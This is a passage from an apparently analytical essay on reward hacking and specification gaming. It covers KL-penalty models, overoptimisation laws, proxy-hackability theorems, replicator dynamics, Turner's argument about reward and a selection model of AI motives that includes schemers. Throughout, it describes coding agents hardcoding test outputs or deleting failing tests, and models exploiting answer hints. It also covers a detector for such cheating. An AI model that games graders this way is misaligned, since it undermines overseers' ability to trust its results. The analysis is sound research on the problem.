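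The dog is not gaming a specification, because its reward measures what it wants and pressing the button earns it less reward. Pressing also takes no less effort than waiting, so Ashton's result doesn't depend on a difference in effort. A barometer reading stops predicting the weather when somebody sets it by hand. The coding agent's designer relies on test results much as the dog relies on the barometer, but the agent can set those results directly and earns a reward for doing so.

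### Costs for an agent that feels no effort

A program does not get tired, so the costs of 0.4 and 0.1 must come from the task or from how the designer trains the agent. One source is an explicit penalty for time or length, like the dog's penalty for waiting. If a designer deducts 0.0001 per token, an honest solution of 4,000 tokens loses 0.4 and a hack of 1,000 tokens loses 0.1.

Discounting can have the same effect as an explicit penalty by reducing the value of delayed rewards. At Ashton's discount factor of 0.95 per step, a reward of 1 loses about 0.40 of its value over ten steps and 0.10 over two. Risk of failure also counts against an option and has its own term in the cost-benefit inequality.

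An investigator can measure all of these without looking at how often the agent games, so they meet the requirement of being measurable apart from the behaviour they explain. A designer who adds a length penalty to save computing time may also make gaming relatively more attractive. If she uses no length penalty, no discounting and a task on which honest work always succeeds, effort gives the agent no reason to game.

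### The price of a rare action

A KL penalty adds a cost of a different kind, because it charges the agent for unusual behaviour, however easy. Let π₀(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, π(a) the probability under the trained policy, and R(a) the expected reward. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all actions of π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), and β sets the strength of the penalty.

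At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise this total. Adding a little to π(a) gains R(a) in reward and loses β(log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1) in penalty. The difference must be the same for every action, or it would pay to move more probability. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β)

where ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use this formula as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

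Taking logarithms shows how the policy fits the cost-benefit account. It favours actions with a high value of R(a) − β log(1/π₀(a)), where the second term penalises actions that are rare under the reference policy π₀. Suppose the reference policy games with probability 0.001 and does honest work with probability 0.2. Gaming earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.3 on average, and everything else earns 0.

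| β | Price of gaming | Price of honest work | Gaming | Honest work | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 8% | 49% | 43% |

At β = 0.1, gaming has a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, compared with 4 for honest work and 0.8 for everything else. Doubling β cuts the exponent from 10 to 5, and gaming almost disappears.

Making gaming rarer in the reference policy has a weaker effect, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the probability. If the reference policy gamed one time in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the penalty at β = 0.1 would rise by only 0.23, and gaming would still make up 31% of behaviour.

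The example also assumes that chance determines whether honest work succeeds. Suppose instead that success depends on which solution the model writes, and the model can learn to write the successful ones. Successful honest solutions then make up 6% of the reference policy's responses (0.3 × 0.2), 60 times the share of gaming. Both earn a reward of 1, so the formula keeps the ratio at 60 to 1 for any β. A KL penalty therefore protects honest work well on tasks where the model already sometimes succeeds and can learn what success requires. Gaming comes to dominate where honest success stays unreliable. This is one way to derive the prediction that gaming rises as honest work gets harder.

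### Why true quality rises before it falls

The table shows what happens to the coding agent under a KL penalty as optimisation gets stronger. It applies the formula to the rewards minus costs given earlier. Average quality equals the share of honest work.

| β | Nothing | Honest work | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 35% | 57% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 69% | 21% |
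| 0.2 | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| 0.1 | under 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 0.05 | under 1% | 2% | 98% |

As β falls, quality rises to a peak near β = 0.3 and then collapses. An action's share grows only while its net reward exceeds the policy's current average. Before training, that average is about 0.32 and honest work's net reward is 0.6, so honest work's share grows at first. Once gaming has raised the average above 0.6, honest work's share shrinks. A designer who checked quality early in training would see it improving.

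Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a curve of this general shape in language models of the GPT-3 family. Asking people for enough judgements would have been expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for them. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised against the smaller ones. They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

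best-of-n: d(A − B·d)

reinforcement learning: d(A − B log d)

where A and B depend on the reward model. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

Noise in the proxy, the simplest explanation for such results, cannot account for the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy equals true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy then predicts Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)) extra points of true reward. If the variances are equal, the designer gets half the gain shown by the score, but she never loses by optimising further. A way to game the proxy that takes little effort can produce a fall, as the table shows, but this is not evidence that one caused the fall in these experiments.

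They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings. The coding example is similar, since β only selects a row of the table.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data do not clearly favor either formula.

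Aouad and colleagues asked how far a designer can safely optimise given the amount of data used to train the reward model. In their model, the best attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed from the reference policy. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Over the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by about 40%. Their measurements fitted √(log M) closely, but for the smallest reward model log M fitted just as well. Their theory limits the gain by the information in the comparisons and the allowed divergence, and includes no cost of effort.

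### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might hope for a proxy that stays safe however hard an agent optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

Their example is a robot cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's policy fixes which rooms it cleans, but becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, then scores 0.6 on the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen every time scores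 0 and is worth 1.

The main theorem generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that includes all small variations in action probabilities around some policy. Within such a set, an unhackable proxy either ranks every policy equally or ranks them all exactly as the true reward does. This is true even if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. The theorem holds because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other, much as any angle between measure and value in Baker's model leaves room for distortion. But for any finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, Skalse and colleagues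 prove that some unhackable proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem does not require a penalty for effort, but a penalty can determine whether a pair is hackable when the list of policies is finite. Suppose the coding agent must always do nothing, always work or always game. Without a penalty, the proxy ranks working and gaming equally, and the true objective ranks gaming and doing nothing equally. The pair is unhackable because the two never rank any policies in opposite orders. Deducting 0.4 for working and 0.1 for gaming makes the proxy rank gaming above working, so the pair becomes hackable. If the agent can mix its behaviours, the pair is hackable even without these deductions, because gaming every time scores 1 with no quality, while working half the time and otherwise doing nothing scores 0.5 with a quality of 0.5.

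Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only conflict involves behaviour that training would never find. They note, for example, that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that later work weight each conflict by the probability that optimisation would encounter it. Costs and rarity, which their definitions leave out, would then matter a good deal.

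Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes, not on the effort of reaching them. They give conditions under which virtually any such proxy leads to worse results than a policy that knows nothing about the world could achieve, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. These conditions are abstract, and whether real systems meet them is an open question. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, it will probably do little harm, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. Their remedy is to limit the agent's capability, and they show that the right limit makes the results valuable as well as safe.

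### Judging a proxy against a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on how designers choose proxies. A proxy must correlate positively (r > 0) with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The coding agent meets both conditions, since r was 0.90 and quality fell from 0.45 to 0.

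This definition is narrower than the usual sense of specification gaming. At β = 0.2, the coding agent games the specification in 32% of episodes, but its quality of 0.64 is better than 0.45, so Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking.

In their traffic example, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys but rewards average speed, and the two go together in ordinary driving. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. This behavior did not involve saving effort.

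The main theorem gives a floor for the change in true reward:

(1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The proxy gain and the change in true reward are both measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², grows much faster than KL as an agent departs from the reference policy. For an agent that always takes one action a, χ² equals 1/π₀(a) − 1, where π₀(a) is the probability that the reference policy takes that action. If the reference policy took the action one time in 1,000, χ² is 999 but KL is only 6.9.

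In the coding example, this can keep the agent doing honest work even when a lower-cost action is available. If the proxy includes the costs, its correlation with quality is 0.80.

| Policy | χ² | Proxy gain | Penalty | Gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work | 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| Always game | 19 | 1.82 | 2.60 | −0.78 |

Gaming yields twice the proxy gain, but a designer who maximises gain minus penalty would prefer the agent that always works. Neither the definition nor the theorem requires a disutility of effort. But the theorem assumes that the new policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does, so its guarantee doesn't cover loopholes that the reference policy never uses.

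Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty applies to. The usual KL penalty compares the agent's choices in each situation with those of the reference policy. Theirs compares how often the agent and the reference policy end up in each situation. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy gives weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time makes nearly the same choices as the reference policy, so the usual penalty stays small even as the reductions add up and take patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

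The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) in three of the five environments. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | χ² on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The KL penalty prevented most of the damage in every case but did not beat the reference policy on the glucose task. For the chatbot, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, and χ² did only slightly better. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, and a designer who cannot observe the true reward would have to estimate that strength.

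A designer also rarely knows which of many possible true rewards her proxy stands for. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore train an agent to do as well as it can under the worst reward function that still has correlation r with the proxy. With the same units as before, their objective comes down to

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

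which is also a floor for the change in true reward. If the coding agent always games, this floor is −0.90 standard deviations, exactly the loss that occurs, while Laidlaw's theorem gives −0.98. Lowering r makes the agent more cautious. As in Laidlaw's theorem, the penalty falls on unfamiliar behaviour and not on effort.

Liu and colleagues report that their method achieves better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's across five environments. Their method maximises worst-case return, so the result supports the algorithm more than it supports the assumption that true rewards are close to the worst case. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which lets a designer see which features are exploited in the worst case.

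### When a KL penalty costs almost nothing

The coding example doesn't show one weakness of a KL penalty, because gaming there can never earn more than 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy as true utility plus an error and examines how often the reference policy produces very large errors. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

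If an agent raises the probability of an error larger than t to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 10 or more. The resulting KL divergence from the reference policy depends on how rare such errors were under that policy.

| t | New probability | KL if the old probability was 1/t³ | KL if the old probability was e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
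| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the agent can gain its extra 10 points with almost no penalty by gaming very rarely, for a very large reward each time. It behaves as before in 99.999% of cases, so true utility barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed proxy, some policy can reach any given score within any KL limit, however small. They do not claim that training would find such a policy. Their proof requires no penalty for effort and concerns only the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

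They also prove that if error and true utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the utility of the optimal policy grows without bound as β shrinks. This result requires independence. For example, suppose utility follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the grader makes errors with a variance of 4 on outputs whose utility lies between −1 and 1, and none on the rest. Selecting for ever higher scores then selects mediocre outputs that the grader overrated, and average utility goes back to 0. Kwa and colleagues think that some dependence between error and utility explains the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

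The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, although one gave ambiguous results on random text. They also searched for text that one of these models would score too highly. Using the best example 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and added less than 0.03 to the reward, so the KL penalty would have worked well against that exploit. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible text, and later reward models may differ.

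A bounded reward, such as a test suite's score of 0 or 1, rules out this failure but not ordinary gaming. In the example where gaming took up 82% of behaviour, no reward exceeded 1.

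## Models in which training selects behaviour and no agent chooses it

With β = 0.1, the KL formula produced an agent that games in 82% of cases. The formula gives the policy that maximises reward minus a penalty, so it looks like a description of a choice. The same 82% also results from a process in which behaviours that receive more than the average reward become more common and the rest become rarer. This selection account is the main rival to the literal reading of the cost-benefit rule, and it implies that behaviour can look calculated without any weighing of costs and benefits.

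### The replicator equation

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how types of animal spread through a population. Applied to a learning agent, it describes how often the agent does each thing it can do. Let p be the probability of a behaviour, R its expected reward, and R̄ the average reward across everything the agent currently does. Then

rate of change of p = p × (R − R̄)

A behaviour grows if it earns more than the average, and its growth is proportional to how common it already is. If rewards stay fixed, the probability at time t is proportional to

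starting probability × exp(R × t)

This is the KL formula with t in place of 1/β, so longer training has the same effect here as a weaker KL penalty.

The table starts from the earlier example, in which gaming had probability 0.001 and reward 1, and honest work had probability 0.2 and average reward 0.3.

| Time | Gaming | Honest work | Everything else | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 80% | 0.06 |
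| 3 | 2% | 38% | 61% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 8% | 49% | 43% | 0.23 |
| 7.57 | 41% | 41% | 17% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 82% | 15% | 3% | 0.87 |

Honest work starts out 200 times as common as gaming. Their rewards differ by 0.7, so this ratio shrinks by a factor of exp(0.7t), and the two become equally common at t = ln(200)/0.7, or about 7.6. Honest work peaks earlier, near t = 5.8, at about half of all behaviour, when the average reward passes 0.3.

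If gaming started with a probability of 0.0001, it would draw level at about 10.9 instead of 7.6. It never appears if its starting probability is zero, because the right-hand side of the equation is then zero whatever the reward.

*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2016) models such dynamics as the result of players' choices. Each player adopts the mixture of actions that maximises cumulative payoff minus a penalty, and the resulting dynamics share several properties with the replicator equation, including the elimination of actions that are always worse than some alternative. Selection and choice can therefore produce the same curve of gaming rising during training, so the curve alone does not establish whether the agent weighed its options.

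### Which learning rules follow the equation

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that a simple rule from 1950s psychology follows the replicator equation when its steps are small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. After an action earns a reward r, the learner closes a fraction s × r of the gap between that action's probability and 1, and shrinks every other probability by the same fraction. Gaming gains whenever the learner games and loses a little whenever something else earns a reward. Averaged over what the learner might do next, the change in the probability of gaming is

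s × p × (R − R̄)

which is the replicator equation multiplied by the step size. The learner needs no estimate of what any action is worth, only the reward it has just received.

The steps must be small for chance to average out. With s = 1, a single reward of 1 would raise the probability of the rewarded action to 1 and keep it there. A working-paper version by Börgers and Sarin also covers conditions under which the match fails. Under those conditions, a second effect appears, called probability matching, which is a tendency to choose actions in proportion to how often they are rewarded instead of settling on the best one.

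Natural policy gradient, a more modern method, also yields the replicator equation. According to *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), each update multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of the product of the step size and the action's estimated value, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. As the step size shrinks, this update becomes that equation, with expected future reward in place of immediate reward. An action with zero probability stays at zero because the update only multiplies and rescales.

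Ordinary policy gradient resembles the replicator equation, as *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, but does not match it exactly. A typical policy stores a number, called a logit, for each action and converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient for each logit is p × (R − R̄), where p is the action's probability, R is its expected reward and R̄ is the policy's average reward. Converting logits into probabilities introduces a second factor of p. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that this extra factor makes learning very slow for actions that have become rare, and proposes a one-line change that removes it.

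The extra factor matters a great deal in the example. Under the replicator equation, gaming initially grows at 94% per unit of time and honest work at 24%. Under ordinary policy gradient with the same step size, the initial rates are about 3% and 8%, so honest work pulls further ahead even though it earns less reward. It makes up more than half of all behaviour after about 11 time units. Gaming still overtakes it eventually, but working the equations forward shows that this takes more than 10,000 time units, and a real run would very probably have ended by then. The reward gap alone therefore does not predict when gaming takes over, or whether it does so before training stops.

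Real training departs from these equations in other ways. In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that three rules with the same small-step limit can behave very differently with larger steps, even in simple two-player games.

The claim that a behaviour with zero probability stays at zero also needs qualification. A policy that uses logits never assigns an action exactly zero probability, but training can reward only what the agent does. If an exploit has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in each episode, a run of a million episodes has about a 0.1% chance of producing it. Neural networks complicate the claim further because many behaviours share the same parameters, whereas the equation treats each behaviour as a separate entry in a table. A coding agent rewarded for deleting one failing test may become more likely to edit the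 other tests, even though it has never done so.

### Selection inside a language model

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model so that selection could be observed directly. The training examples were multiple-choice questions labelled A or B, with responses that followed one of two patterns. In the first, the response began "I am Alice", answered A questions correctly and refused B questions. In the second, it began "I am Bob", answered B questions correctly and refused A questions. After this fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

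They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions alone, rewarding only correct answers. The model came to call itself Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. When they trained on B instead, the model came to call itself Bob, and its accuracy on A collapsed.

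The model could have produced this result without considering which name would earn reward. Answers in the Alice pattern earned reward, so the pattern became more common, and so did the refusals that came with it. But Barzdukas and colleagues had installed both patterns beforehand, and they concede that the set-up is small and artificial. Their experiment shows that reinforcement learning can work by reweighting existing habits, but not how much of ordinary training works that way.

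They also analysed what ordinary policy gradient does to a mixture of fixed policies. The weight of any policy that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. Among policies tied for best, the one that starts ahead increases its lead because of the extra factor of p. Under the replicator equation, which lacks that factor, the ratio between tied policies would stay constant.

Another of their experiments shows the effect of a pattern's initial share. They installed three patterns, which answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused questions from later years. The patterns made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples. Training on 2025 questions rewarded the second and third patterns equally, since both answer them. The second pattern had started with three times as many examples as the third and ended with 81% of the model's behaviour. Further training on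 2026 questions moved 96% of behaviour to the third. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because none of the installed patterns answered them and training never rewarded an answer.

### The same dispute about firms

Economists had this argument decades earlier. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) describes a long controversy that followed a 1939 study by Hall and Hitch, who found that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on full cost. Standard theory assumed that they compared the extra cost and extra revenue of each unit. If the businessmen had described their pricing accurately, economists needed another reason to keep assuming that firms maximise profit.

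Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) proposes dropping the assumption that firms maximise profit while keeping most of the analysis. He argues that firms cannot maximise profit under real uncertainty, but that those that make losses disappear. An economist who knows the conditions for survival can therefore predict what the surviving firms will look like, whatever their owners were thinking. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) uses his example of drivers leaving Chicago. Suppose they pick roads at random and only one road has petrol stations. An observer further out will find cars only on that road and may think the drivers planned ahead. If the petrol is moved to a different road, the observer will find cars only on that one, even though the drivers still choose at random.

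Alchian's criterion for survival was positive profit, not maximum profit, so a mediocre firm survives if its rivals are worse. Friedman went further in 1953 and treated natural selection among firms as a reason to trust the hypothesis that they maximise profit. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, likewise read Alchian as allowing economists to model firms as if they were rational, because markets "adopt" the firms that fit best.

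In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter described firms as bundles of routines, or settled ways of doing things that persist from year to year. They objected that competition can favour only the best of the routines already in use. Even then, profitable firms must expand, which some don't, and conditions must last long enough for better routines to spread.

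Their most damaging point is that competition tests a routine only in circumstances that arise and persist. Two firms may behave identically at today's prices but quite differently after a new tax, and past competition would not have favoured one over the other. Selection therefore supports the as-if model of maximisation best under familiar conditions and least for predicting how firms respond to changes such as a new tax, which is what economists mostly use it for.

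Much the same is true of a trained agent. If training has thoroughly tested its behaviour on one kind of task with one kind of grader, the cost-benefit inequality may predict that behaviour well. But selection alone gives no reason to expect it to keep doing so after a designer changes the audit rate and stops training.

### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. He was responding to the many people who expected highly capable agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue reward for its own sake. He later limited the argument to policy gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment.

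Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running at the time, such as those for recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button changes its behaviour. It could press the button itself, but Turner sees no reason why it would. It has never received reward for thinking about the button, and a robot that cares about clearing rubbish might well avoid pressing it, since doing so would train it to care about something else.

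Turner thinks that training can select agents for high reward without producing agents that aim at reward. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but most people do not aim at that. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its world, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching goals. Mathematical guarantees that an algorithm will find the best policy don't show that trained agents will aim at reward either, because they typically require the agent to keep trying every action, which an agent in the real world could not survive.

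Turner's argument is less relevant to specification gaming than its title suggests. In a later essay, he distinguishes gaming from what he calls reward optimisation, in which an agent tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the code that computes it. Writing the expected outputs into a program is gaming, which his original claim did not rule out, and he agrees that current language models do this often.

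Turner's claim also doesn't refute the literal cost-benefit account. A coding agent that doesn't care about reward might still want its tests to pass, compare the effort of solving the problem with the effort of faking a solution, and choose to fake it. Turner's argument does remove one motive for weighing costs and benefits, the desire for reward. It also offers an explanation of gaming that doesn't involve weighing them: the agent once hardcoded an answer, earned reward, and became more likely to do it again.

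His critics have mostly questioned how many systems the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records that the writer gwern disputed it, maintaining that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some algorithms plan explicitly, searching possible futures for the one with the highest estimated reward. An algorithm that does no planning may still train a network that plans, just as evolution does no planning but produced people who do. We can therefore infer little about an agent from the simplicity of the update rule that trained it.

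Turner has since withdrawn one part of the argument, his 2022 assumption that an agent early in training would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Before reinforcement learning begins, language models have already been trained on a great deal of text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it. In the replicator equation, the initial share of reward-seeking is therefore above zero. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, though he still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

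### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), apply selection to whatever inside an AI system drives its behaviour. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, calls these drivers cognitive patterns. It asks which patterns lead to actions in training that cause training to keep the pattern, so that it still influences behaviour once people are using the system. The post describes three kinds that would do well:

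- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it such as continued influence, for its own sake.
- Schemers have some unrelated long-term goal and score well in training because that gives them the power to pursue it later.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that happen to fit the training tasks, such as hardcoding test cases and flattering the user.

Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges would all game a reward whenever they could, so they can look the same in training but behave differently afterwards. Faced with an unfamiliar grader, a fitness-seeker will look for new ways to satisfy it, while a kludge will probably reuse tricks that worked before. A schemer may stop gaming altogether if gaming no longer serves its goal.

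Selection and choice are compatible in this model. Selection may explain how an agent came to have its dispositions, and one of those dispositions may be to weigh costs and benefits. The cost-benefit account would then be literally true of that agent, even though no choice was involved in producing it. In a kludge, selection fully explains the behaviour, and the agent does no weighing.

If the three kinds earn exactly the same reward, the outcome depends on the dispositions the model acquired in its earlier training on text. The replicator equation keeps the ratio of the three kinds at its starting value, and ordinary policy gradient widens the lead of whichever kind was most common at the start.

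However, agents with trained habits and agents that weigh their options need not earn the same reward. Suppose training includes 100 kinds of task, each with its own loophole. A habit of exploiting one loophole raises reward on one kind of task, while a general disposition to work out what the grader accepts raises it on all of them. Varied training could therefore favour agents that weigh their options. Turner raised a similar possibility in his original essay, noting that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward because many tasks would reinforce it at once. He added that such training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

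The follow-up post concedes that the model leaves out reflection, through which an AI system might revise its own motives, and says that reflection could be the main cause of those motives. It also compares AI systems with people, who get much of their motivation from culture and not directly from natural selection. A model of selection could describe training correctly and still poorly predict the behaviour of systems that have long memories, learn while in use, or influence one another.

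### Where selection and choice predict different things

One way to tell the two accounts apart is to change the payoffs after training stops, as with the circling boat. The table lists other ways, comparing a pure habit with an agent that weighs payoffs and believes what it is told.

| Change | Habit selected by training | Agent that weighs payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal an exploit that never occurred in training | No use of it, unless it resembles a rewarded one | Uses it if it pays |
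| Stop training and stop giving reward for gaming | Gaming continues | Gaming stops |
| Change which route the agent discovers first | Final behaviour may differ | Same behaviour once it knows both routes |
| Announce new payoffs without further training | No change | Changes at once |

The first test works only if the agent learns that the exploit exists. Even an agent that weighs its options perfectly won't choose an exploit it doesn't know about, so the experimenter should describe the exploit and how to use it. The result is harder to interpret for language models because they have encountered descriptions of cheating in text, and may already know about an exploit that hasn't come up in reinforcement learning.

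The second test is what happens to a habit when its reward disappears. If training stops at t = 10 in the example, the policy in the replicator equation stops changing, and gaming stays at 82% of behaviour even if it no longer earns anything. If training continues but gaming earns nothing, honest work takes about 5.7 more time units to become as common as gaming. Ordinary policy gradient can take much longer. Hennes and colleagues illustrate this with a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The learner had nearly stopped playing tails by the switch and was slow to return to it. It did even worse when they added a third action that always lost.

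Under selection, the order of training tasks matters because a behaviour's growth depends on how common it and its competitors already are. Suppose the loophole is closed for the first 10 time units, so that gaming earns nothing and honest work becomes about 4,000 times as common. Once the loophole opens, gaming takes 11.9 time units to become as common as honest work, compared with 7.6 if the loophole is open from the start. If training ends before then, the agent remains mostly honest. With ordinary policy gradient and equal rewards, whichever behaviour is more common at first remains so. A designer who believed the selection account would therefore want to train on tasks without loopholes first. For an agent that weighs payoffs, the order should make no difference once it knows what each route offers.

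Announcing payoffs is the most direct test of whether an agent weighs them, but a habit can also depend on words in the prompt. Alice, for example, answered questions labelled A and refused the same questions labelled B. If earlier training fined gaming only when the prompt mentioned an audit, an agent could learn to behave honestly whenever it sees the word, without weighing the fine. The experimenter can check for this by varying the numbers in the report's first example. An agent that reacts only to the word "audit" would behave the same way whatever the numbers, while one that weighs the stakes would game at a 10% chance of a fine of 2 and work honestly if either the chance rose to 40% or the fine rose to 8.

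## Experiments that change how hard gaming and honest work are

An experimenter can also test the cost-benefit rule by keeping rewards and audits fixed and changing how hard gaming or honest work is. If the rule holds, an agent will game less when gaming takes more effort, and more when honest work gets harder. Researchers have tried both changes, mostly with language models, and gaming has usually risen or fallen as predicted. It is less clear that the difference in effort was the cause, because a loophole that takes more effort to use is often also harder to find.

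### A hint that needs working out

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, researchers made a loophole harder to exploit by adding arithmetic. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on math problems that came with a hint to the answer. In one version, the hint was a plain number, such as 12. In the other three, the model had to compute the number in one, two or three steps, for instance from 3 × 3 + 3. With the plain hint, the model earned close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each extra arithmetic step slowed learning, but all four versions ended with a reward near 1.

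The rule predicts the end point. Three steps of arithmetic are still much easier than most of the problems, so gaming keeps a large advantage over honest work. The rule can't explain the delay, because it compares payoffs and doesn't cover how long learning takes. The selection account predicts a delay because an untrained model will copy a plain number by chance more often than it will work out an expression and submit the result. The harder loophole therefore starts with a smaller share of behaviour and takes longer to spread.

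The experiment used only one model and tracked reward rather than the number of gamed answers. Even its hardest hint was easy. A hint that took as much computation as the problem would have shown whether gaming stops when its advantage disappears.

The arithmetic also made gaming easier to detect, because a model that has to compute the hint tends to write the computation down. A larger model that read this reasoning could spot the more complex hints but missed the plain ones. If a designer penalized detected gaming, a loophole that took more effort would therefore also carry a higher expected penalty, and an experimenter would have trouble separating the effect of the effort from the effect of the penalty.

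### Measuring effort by cutting the reasoning short

The same researchers built a detector, TRACE, on the assumption that gaming takes less effort than solving the task. They cut off a model's written reasoning at various points, force the model to answer immediately, and record the average reward at each cut. In mathematics, they sample five answers per cut. The score is the area under the curve of average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept.

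If a model copies a hint and then writes a page of plausible algebra, it can give the rewarded answer from the first cut onwards, so the area is close to 1. A model that needs its algebra might get no reward until it has written 80% of it, which gives an area of about 0.2. TRACE flags a response if its area is above the model's average before reinforcement learning.

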